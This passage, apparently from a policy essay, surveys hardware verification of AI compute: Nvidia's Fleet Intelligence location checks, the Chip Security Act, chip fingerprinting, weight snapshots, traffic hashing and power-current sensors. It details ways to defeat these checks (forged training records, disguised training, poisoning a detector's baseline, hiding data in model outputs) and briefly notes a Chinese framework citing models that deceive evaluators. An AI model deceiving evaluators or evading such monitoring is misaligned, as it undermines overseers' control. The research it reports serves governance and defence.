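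A later estimate, which Transformer also credits to IAPS, is much higher. It is based on 100 to 500 servers near major data centres at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate is probably higher because it allows for more precise location and better-placed servers. Even the top of the range is only about the price of 500 H100s. These estimates cover only the servers, and the staff needed to investigate suspicious results could easily cost more.

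### From the paper to Nvidia's software

Brass and Aarne argued that Nvidia and AMD could probably add location verification through a software update, because their chips already contained security processors that could hold keys and sign messages. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google's cloud, according to Transformer. The demonstration supports the claim that existing chips can respond to a verification request, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against a smuggler.

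In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. By December Nvidia had built its own software for this. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* cites a Reuters report that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

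Nvidia made the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May (Nvidia, 2026). Customers install a small program on each server that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, where they can see which chips are running hot, failing or idle. The software can also attest to the identity and integrity of the hardware. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it.

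Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software less voluntary. In November 2026, it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips have stayed there.

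Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but it leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

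It is hard to say how much of this was due to Brass and Aarne. Nvidia's method resembles the one they recommended, and later proposals cite their paper. But other researchers were suggesting security features for AI chips at about the same time, and a report co-authored by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended a similar approach in 2025. Nvidia was also facing a bill in Congress and a smuggling scandal. I suspect that political pressure explains why Nvidia acted, and that the research allowed politicians to ask for something specific.

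### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The bill would require chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are. They would also have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

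The bill became less demanding as it moved through Congress. The original set a deadline of 180 days after it became law, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this mechanism need not locate chips electronically. The department could choose periodic on-site audits or inventories instead.

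The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence act. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence act already contained it by 11 November. Eastland reported that the chip bill would still accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the defence act at the end of December, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027.

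Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and that requiring "periodic" inspections does not guarantee this. This seems right, and it matters more than the number of inspectors. Suppose a million controlled chips are abroad, eight to a server, and an inspector can check the serial numbers of 100 servers a day. One complete count would take 1,250 working days, or about a year for five inspectors, plus travel. It is harder to get permission to enter foreign data centres at short notice, and to know what happens between visits. Electronic checks help with the second problem because officials can repeat them every day.

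The committee's version also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Fleet Intelligence makes it difficult for Nvidia to argue that location checks are not feasible. But the limit might stop officials from requiring a better technique that engineers perfect in, say, 2028. The act also directs the department to study further safeguards, so Congress could revisit the limit later.

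### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, described the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds.

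So Nvidia can build such a system. Engineers disagree less than politicians do about whether it would withstand a determined smuggler. Brass and Aarne think the delay check would deter companies that are afraid of being caught, and probably also companies willing to spend heavily on cheating in secret. But they think a well-resourced government that does not mind being discovered could get around it. They compare the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

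Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is more pessimistic. He argues that criminals would evade the checks while honest American companies paid for them, and that hackers would target any system that records where chips are. He would rather governments examined customers and resellers more closely. But the two approaches work well together, because officials have a good reason to examine a customer whose chips stop responding to location checks.

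Hoefer's best objection is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American bank or training a model for a Chinese company that rents it. The implementation plan acknowledges this limit. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access addresses rentals by requiring suppliers to identify their customers, which distance measurements cannot do.

### Silent chips and too few inspectors

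A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot answer a challenge. This happens for many innocent reasons, including repairs, resale and owners isolating their networks for security. If officials ignore chips that don't respond, the check will catch only careless smugglers, but treating all of them as stolen will mean accusing many honest companies.

The usual proposal is for owners to report when they sell or retire a chip, and for the government or the chipmaker to keep a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be. If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the owner then has to explain why. Brass and Aarne describe location verification as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips. The check works best on companies that expect to keep buying. A neocloud that wants another 10,000 chips has a strong reason to show that it still has the last 10,000, while a shell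 company that intends to disappear after one purchase does not.

BIS, which AI Frontiers calls "sorely underfunded", would have to follow up on failed checks. Location data could help its inspectors decide which sites to visit first, but it could also swamp them with false alarms. If landmarks checked a million chips every day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, BIS would have 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeating the measurement removes errors caused by brief congestion, but not those caused by a damaged cable that slows every reply from a data centre for a week. A useful system therefore needs people who understand networks well enough to recognise the cable fault before anyone sends an inspector.

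### Backdoors and kill switches

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. After the Chip Security Act was introduced in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea. American critics compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government proposal that would have given officials a way to read encrypted communications.

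The delay check needs neither feature. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where the chip was. His point holds for the method that Brass and Aarne proposed, but Fleet Intelligence's agent also sends data on how busy the chips are, how much power they use and their faults. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can inspect it, but a foreign government might still dislike an American company holding so much data about its computing.

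Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off, but some supporters of location checks would like to go further. Brass and Aarne discuss chips that stop working or slow down if nobody can verify their location, and the implementation plan suggests the same penalty once engineers have thoroughly tested the system. Customers therefore have some reason to see tracking as a first step towards a kill switch. Automatic disabling would also make mistakes much more harmful. The damaged cable in the earlier example could shut down a data centre, instead of leading to some awkward telephone calls as it would with reporting alone.

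### Lost sales

Chip companies worry that foreign customers will buy from Huawei instead of accepting chips that report to the United States. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, describes a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which they advertised as free of American rules. The former congressman voted for the measure and now considers it a mistake.

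He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. No law required chips to be tracked in either year, so such a requirement cannot have caused the increase. It is better explained by China's general effort to replace American chips and by the limits on selling them.

Location checks could make it easier to sell abroad, unlike the satellite rules, which made it harder. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian company that can prove its chips have stayed in Malaysia has a better case for a licence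 than one that can only promise to keep them there. Brass and Aarne made this argument in 2024, suggesting that tracking could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. The benefit depends on BIS favouring companies that verify where their chips are, because otherwise those companies will pay for tracking and get nothing in return.

### Identifying a chip by its flaws

The delay check relies on the secret key inside each chip. Someone who has the chip and advanced laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key, and a landmark could then no longer verify which device had answered. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny physical differences left by manufacturing.

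The program makes many parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies between chips, and the record of that order serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which parts compete and how long they wait. Each new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an answer to one seed can't be reused for another. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record, and time the reply.

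Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and used the other two as tests. The closest match in the records was the right chip in 98.8% of tests, with a 95% interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Guessing would have succeeded about 4% of the time. When they used the better match from two test runs, they identified every chip correctly, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

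This result is promising, but it comes from only 24 chips. Among millions, some fingerprints would be much more alike than any two in that sample. However, a landmark would usually only have to check whether a reply matched the record of the chip expected to send it. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, warms up or is moved, or that an attacker could not predict a chip's answers. Showing the latter would take repeated attempts to break the system and, ideally, help from people who know the inside of Nvidia's designs.

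The program is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a message typically takes to travel between nearby cities. If the running time varied by only 1%, the reply could arrive 29 milliseconds early or late, which corresponds to a distance error of 2,900 kilometres. The program would have to run much faster or much more consistently before its timing could help locate a chip.

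Recording the fingerprints would also occupy each new chip for almost 12 hours, assuming eight runs for each of the 1,825 seeds needed to check it daily for five years. A manufacturer could record fewer runs or check less often, but either would weaken the system.

### Who does the work

Very few people have worked on this problem, and they come from different fields. James Petrie, who argued publicly that Nvidia could add the feature with modest effort, was a firmware engineer at Intel before joining the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Tee did the fingerprinting study during a research fellowship, and Happel works at the company TamperSec. The implementation plan draws on interviews with seven professors, several of whom study how to locate computers on the internet.

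If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department will need security engineers to help decide which mechanisms satisfy it. A chipmaker might propose that customers run a software agent once a month and submit a list of serial numbers. A security engineer would ask where the signing key is stored, whether the server beside the chip could send the chip's response instead, and how the department would notice if the chip was moved the day after the report. The engineer could then recommend more frequent checks at some sites and random visits at others.

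Much of the missing evidence would cost little to collect. A network engineer with permission from a few data centres in Johor could rent servers in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok, measure the delays for several months, and publish how often chips known to be in Malaysia fail the check. That would give officials a measured false-alarm rate for the region where they most need one.

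## Proving to others how computing power was used

A company can keep all its chips where it promised and still use them to train a model it agreed not to train. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has tried to work out how a developer or a government could prove what it did with its chips without handing over its code or models. This was the third item on the 2020 list of things a hardware expert might do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), published two months before that list, proposed ways for developers to make claims that outsiders could check. Its hardware proposals were security features for AI chips, precise measurement of compute, and more computing power for academics to test companies' claims. Engineers have since produced detailed designs and a few laboratory results, but no agreement between developers or states relies on them yet.

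### Why restraint needs proof

Suppose two developers both think that the next, much larger training run would be dangerous. Each values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it goes ahead alone, 1 if both go ahead and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, then

value of holding back = 3p

value of going ahead = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is the better choice only if p, the probability that the other developer also holds back, is above 1/2. If being left behind would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0, p has to be above 7/8. Because neither developer can see what the other is doing, both may go ahead with a run that neither wants. Good evidence that the other developer isn't using its chips for such a run raises p.

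American politicians already reason this way. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

A party that would most like to go ahead alone will keep an agreement only if it expects the other side to catch it cheating in time to respond, even if it can see that the other side is holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that have agreed to pause. In the model, cooperation can last when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. A hidden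 cluster that would need 12 months at the start of a pause would need less than five months a year later if its compute had grown by a factor of 2.5. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation holds only through month 18.9. That date depends on assumed numbers, but it seems right that monitoring fast enough for the first year of a pause may be too slow by the third.

### Declared work and undeclared chips

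Researchers use "prover" for the party that makes a claim about its compute and "verifier" for the party that checks the claim. The prover might be a company and the verifier its national regulator, or both might be states.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking the work that the prover declares and ruling out undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier checks that the prover's models came from the training runs it reported and that they meet the agreed rules, for example by passing a test for whether they help people build weapons. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier has to establish that known data centres did only the declared work and that the prover has no hidden ones.

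Most of the engineering work so far concerns chips the verifier already knows about, so even perfect monitoring of those chips would miss a secret data centre.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that many later proposals cite. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works like this:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, firmware on each chip pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory to storage that the prover controls. The chip or a central server keeps a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data, but from which nobody can recover the data.
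2. The prover keeps a record of every training run, including the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights at regular intervals.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a list of all the prover's chips. An inspector checks each one's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and collects its hashes.
4. For each hash, the prover supplies the record of the training run that produced it. The two sides rerun a few short stretches of that run, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and check that they get nearly the same result.
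5. If the record is genuine, the verifier uses it to check the rules, for example a limit on total compute or a ban on training with examples of cyberattacks.

The snapshots have to come at random times, because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The reruns happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster takes in the prover's data and weights and outputs only the verdict.

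### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99% chance of missing the run. The chance of missing it 300 times in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so an inspector who checks 300 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips used, so 300 would also be enough for a developer with 10 million chips that used 100,000. If the share were 0.1%, the inspector would need about 3,000.

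This sum rests on several assumptions:

- The list of chips is complete. If the 10,000 chips are not on it, no number of inspections will find them.
- Every chip in the run still holds evidence of it. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips would have none after a month, which lowers the 95% to about 94%.
- The owner cannot swap or alter chips after learning which ones the inspector chose.
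- The inspector can recognise the evidence. A snapshot from early in a run proves nothing, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit promises only to catch runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier can allow for this by halving the limit it tests for.

Shavit estimated that the world would need about 232 inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. The estimate assumes that there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year. Under those assumptions, about 232,000 inspections would be needed each year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

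*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors in Shavit's estimate. But the largest known training run, for Grok 4, was about 50 times larger than the one in Shavit's example, and a run that uses 50 times more chip-time can be caught with one-fiftieth as many random samples. Ten inspectors could catch a hidden run of that size. Random sampling therefore takes few inspectors if the rules cover only the very largest runs, but the number needed rises quickly as the limit falls.

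### Forged records

Rerunning only parts of a training run saves money, but it may miss the parts that were faked. Suppose a record contains 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten, at 1% of the cost of the original run. If the forger had to fake 30% of the segments, the verifier has a 97% chance of rerunning at least one faked segment. If faking 1% is enough, the chance is only about 10%.

Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of this test, which were designed to settle who had trained a model. A state might also spend more on a forgery than the training run cost. Because two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge, the verifier has to accept a near match, which a forger can exploit.

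Shavit suggests that the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, by having the chips log a hash of them. This stops the prover from inventing data afterwards to fit the weights the chips saved. Shavit acknowledges that this doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts at problems become its training data. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

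AI chips also run weather models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish these from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the scheme would not show how they were used.

### Security features on the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes lighter mechanisms that rely on the chip itself. In the simplest, a meter counts clock cycles or another proxy for the number of operations. As in the location check, the chip signs the total with its secret key, so a verifier can confirm which chip produced the figure and that nobody changed it. This uses remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant party its identity and which software it is running. A regulator could add up the signed totals to check whether a run had passed 10^26 operations,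 without learning anything about the model.

A regulator can calculate the total computing power used in training only if it knows which chips took part, and a developer could report only half of them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that chips encrypt the data they exchange and share keys only with an approved set of other chips. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the rest of its server, but encrypting the faster links between chips would probably take extra hardware. Even then, a developer could break the protection on a few chips and use them to pass combined training updates between clusters it had reported as separate, which is far easier than breaking the protection on every chip.

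A stricter version makes the chip stop or slow down once it has used up a licence for a certain amount of work. The issuer signs each licence, which names one chip and has a number that the chip accepts only once, so an owner cannot copy, reuse or forge it. Intel already sells extra processor features in a similar way. But whoever issues the licences can also shut the chip down, which goes beyond proving how it was used.

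All of these mechanisms are difficult to secure because the chip's owner may be the attacker. Chip security mostly protects owners from other people, but these mechanisms have to withstand an owner with a laboratory and unlimited time. They are much more useful against a company that fears getting caught than against a government that does not. Changing a chip's design also takes years, so O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that engineers can add to existing chips.

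### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

In a paper that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring a data centre's connections to the outside world instead of its chips. A secret training run is of little use to the prover if the finished model cannot leave the data centre.

One proposed device intercepts all data passing through the cables between the cluster and the outside, hashes it, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a separate secure facility. Staff there rerun the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers.

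Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that only hashes get out. To stop the prover from hiding messages in the parts of network packets that can hold arbitrary values, the device overwrites those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result. The device then sends the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to hide a message in their timing.

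The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Reruns do not match perfectly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the prover could leak a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such software in 2026. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

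The device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. However, other engineers have built parts of such a device that work at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That would be worth the money, because attackers could then try to defeat real equipment. The design also needs safeguards to ensure that the building has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio, and it cannot stop a secret computation whose only valuable output is a very short answer.

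### Enclosures and guarantee processors

Many attacks on a chip start with opening the equipment around it. Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can see. A more active kind of enclosure detects the intrusion and wipes the chip's secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign claims about its work.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", in the same box as the AI chip. It would sit between the chip and everything outside, where it could read all the data and instructions that pass through. It could then report on the chip's work or enforce rules about it. If someone tampered with the box, the device could blow tiny fuses that destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions that chipmakers would build in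 and others that engineers could fit to existing chips.

The appeal of guarantee processors is that governments could install new rules as software, so they would not have to decide now which rules they will want in 2030. The main objection is that this same flexibility lets whoever can approve new software change what every such chip is allowed to do. A design that could only count operations would be less useful, but also harder for a future government to abuse.

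Building the box is difficult too. AI servers run hot, so the box has to let coolant in and out without leaving a gap for a probe. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so technicians need a way to replace them without setting off the alarm.

### Checking work by the current a chip draws

The most concrete results so far come from measuring the electric current that chips draw. Training and inference make this current rise and fall in different patterns, which a sensor around the power cable can detect without access to the chip or its software.

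Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped such a sensor to one Nvidia H200 at the engineering firm Amodo Design. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during training and inference. A program trained on labelled recordings could tell training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were not in those recordings. When the operator tried to disguise a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, detection fell to between 48% and 88%. A second test, which looked for each update to the weights, raised detection to at least 98%.

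A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss new methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used recordings of permitted work alone to build a detector that flags anything different. The experiment used 23.4 hours of current measurements from an H200. Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once, and making its timing irregular. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Over a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

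The weak point is the recording of permitted work. The verifier makes it on the operator's chips, so the operator can try to corrupt it by running training at the same time. In one test, Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, into the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The detector then missed every window of one kind of hidden training, and permitted work raised fewer alarms than before, so nothing seemed wrong. Running known training as a check did not reveal the problem either, because the detector still caught undisguised training. An inspector would have to make sure that the chip did only permitted work during those 28 minutes, which is the original problem over a much shorter time.

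These are good results for a first test, but the conditions were easy. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. However, that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and a verifier looking for large runs could ignore any alarm that did not appear on thousands of chips at once.

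The designs differ in what they would cost and in how far engineers have got with them.

| Design | What the verifier learns | What stays secret | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and training records (Shavit) | Whether a chip's work matches a declared run that kept the rules | Data and weights, if the trusted cluster is secure | Pauses, storage and reruns | Design; nobody has a forgery-proof record |
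| Meters and attestation on the chip (O'Gara and colleagues) | Signed totals of work done | The model and its data | New chip designs for the strongest versions | Some parts exist in current chips |
| Traffic recording (Cankaya and colleagues) | Hashes of all data in and out, and the results of later checks | The data itself | A few months of engineering for a demonstration | Software simulation |
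| Guarantee processor in an enclosure (Petrie and Aarne) | Whatever the installed rules report | Whatever the rules leave out | An extra processor and a secure box for each chip or group of chips | Design |
| Current sensor (Kimpson) | Whether the chip's activity fits the declared work | Code, data and weights | A sensor and recorder for each chip | Tests on one chip |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that the tools that proposals for international agreements depend on "do not yet exist at governance grade". That seems right for all five. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine chip features, network taps and sensors so that a cheater would have to defeat each one separately. But they expect that cheaters could get around all three until much more research is done.

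### Chips nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of verification that will fail first. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the earlier assumptions about GPT-4, 10,000 H100s could repeat its training in 78 days, but would need more than five years for a run the size of Grok 4's. An agreement about the largest runs could therefore work even if some chips were hidden, but an agreement to stop anyone from training a model like GPT-4 could not. Hidden chips will become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve.

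New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each one from the factory to a monitored building, so only existing chips would have to be found. Shavit suggests similar tracking, with an international group of governments keeping the directory of owners.

People may be more useful than instruments for finding chips that are already missing. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work as three separate ways to verify an agreement. These methods need little new technology and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret violation and how loyal those people are. A state that wanted some verification within a year would probably begin with them.

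### Secrecy and surveillance

Developers will not let a rival's government read their code, and have good reason to fear that inspectors might leak their weights. The usual answer is to show hashes to the verifier and run the sensitive checks on a trusted cluster. This moves much of the risk to the cluster, which would at times hold the models of every company under inspection and be an obvious target for spies. Shavit acknowledges that such clusters may be hard to maintain.

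Recording traffic also puts users' privacy at risk. To answer the verifier's challenges, a company must keep its customers' questions and the model's answers for as long as the agreement requires. If the 200,000-chip cluster sends out about 200 bytes with each token, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, it would produce roughly 7 petabytes a day. They expect storage to cost little compared with the data centre. The risk to privacy seems to be a bigger problem, since police, courts and thieves could all try to obtain conversations that the company might otherwise have deleted.

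A government could also use a system that shows which company trains what, and can switch chips off, to punish its critics or favour its friends. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only clusters of thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Shavit excludes personal computers entirely, arguing that policing them would be unethical. These limits are sensible, but a later government could lower the threshold, and would be under pressure to do so if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous.

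So the objection is strongest against licences and traffic recording, and weakest against sensors that measure electric current. These sensors reveal little beyond the type of work a chip is doing, unless they record in enough detail to expose its encryption keys. This is a reason to develop them first, even if they turn out to prove less than the other methods.

### Chips already in use

When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. The number is now in the millions and grows every month. If chipmakers began adding better features in 2028 and the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up 16% of it after two years and about 6% after three. That would be a small share for an agreement about the largest training runs, but it would still amount to millions of chips, enough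 to train many models as good as today's.

Electric current sensors and traffic recording avoid much of this problem, because they work on the cables around a chip. They also have a political advantage, because a sensor that both the United States and China have taken apart and examined could monitor chips from either Nvidia or Huawei. China increasingly uses Huawei's chips, and neither country would trust a meter designed by the other's chipmaker.

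### Would states agree to it?

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties because it could inspect American ones in return. Baker and colleagues think that an AI disaster or a near miss could lead states to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Having working verification equipment ready would then matter a great deal.

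Interest in restraint grew during 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI executives argued that developers might need to pace their work if models outpaced the available safeguards. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. These evaluators could learn most of what a hardware monitor would show, and much sooner. But no government is likely to give a rival's evaluators such access, so hardware monitoring is more useful between states than within one country. China's latest safety framework names risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to watch training.

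In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect warnings about incidents rather than comprehensive rules. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, said the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

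This shows that both governments take some of the risks seriously, but neither has offered to let the other check its training runs, and an incident channel can work without such checks. Verification research might reach them through unofficial meetings of experts, which diplomats call Track Two. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in such meetings. He said that years of them had made possible the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

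Export policy could create demand for verification sooner than a treaty would. If the US government could confirm how foreign buyers used their chips, it might allow sales that it now blocks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that officials would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, but think that verification could at least keep controls from spreading to more countries.

Stricter checks are not always better. Shavit points out that very demanding verification may have made states less willing to comply with past arms control agreements. Even perfect verification also does not make a rule a good one. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not show whether the model is safe.

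### What the engineers do, and who pays them

This work involves several trades. Chip security engineers design ways to store keys and check firmware, then try to break them. Network engineers build equipment that can inspect and rewrite millions of packets a second without slowing the data centre. Cryptographers work out what each side must commit to, and when, so that neither can cheat. Mechanical engineers design enclosures that resist drills but still let heat escape. Specialists in signals and machine learning interpret the sensor data.

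An engineer who wanted to extend Kimpson's experiment, for example, might fit sensors to an eight-chip server and train a model across all eight chips while the server also answered users' questions. A colleague who knew exactly how the detector works would have a week to hide the training. If the colleague succeeded, the engineer would publish the method, and the next detector would have to catch it. Kimpson has released the recordings, so the engineer could do much of the analysis without spending money.

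Most of the employers are small research groups and universities. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and did this research with MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Cankaya is affiliated with MATS and the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, and his co-authors include people at the nonprofit SaferAI, the AI company Martian and RWTH Aachen University. Baker, Kulp and Heim wrote their report at RAND. TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, and Amodo Design hosted the chip for both current experiments.

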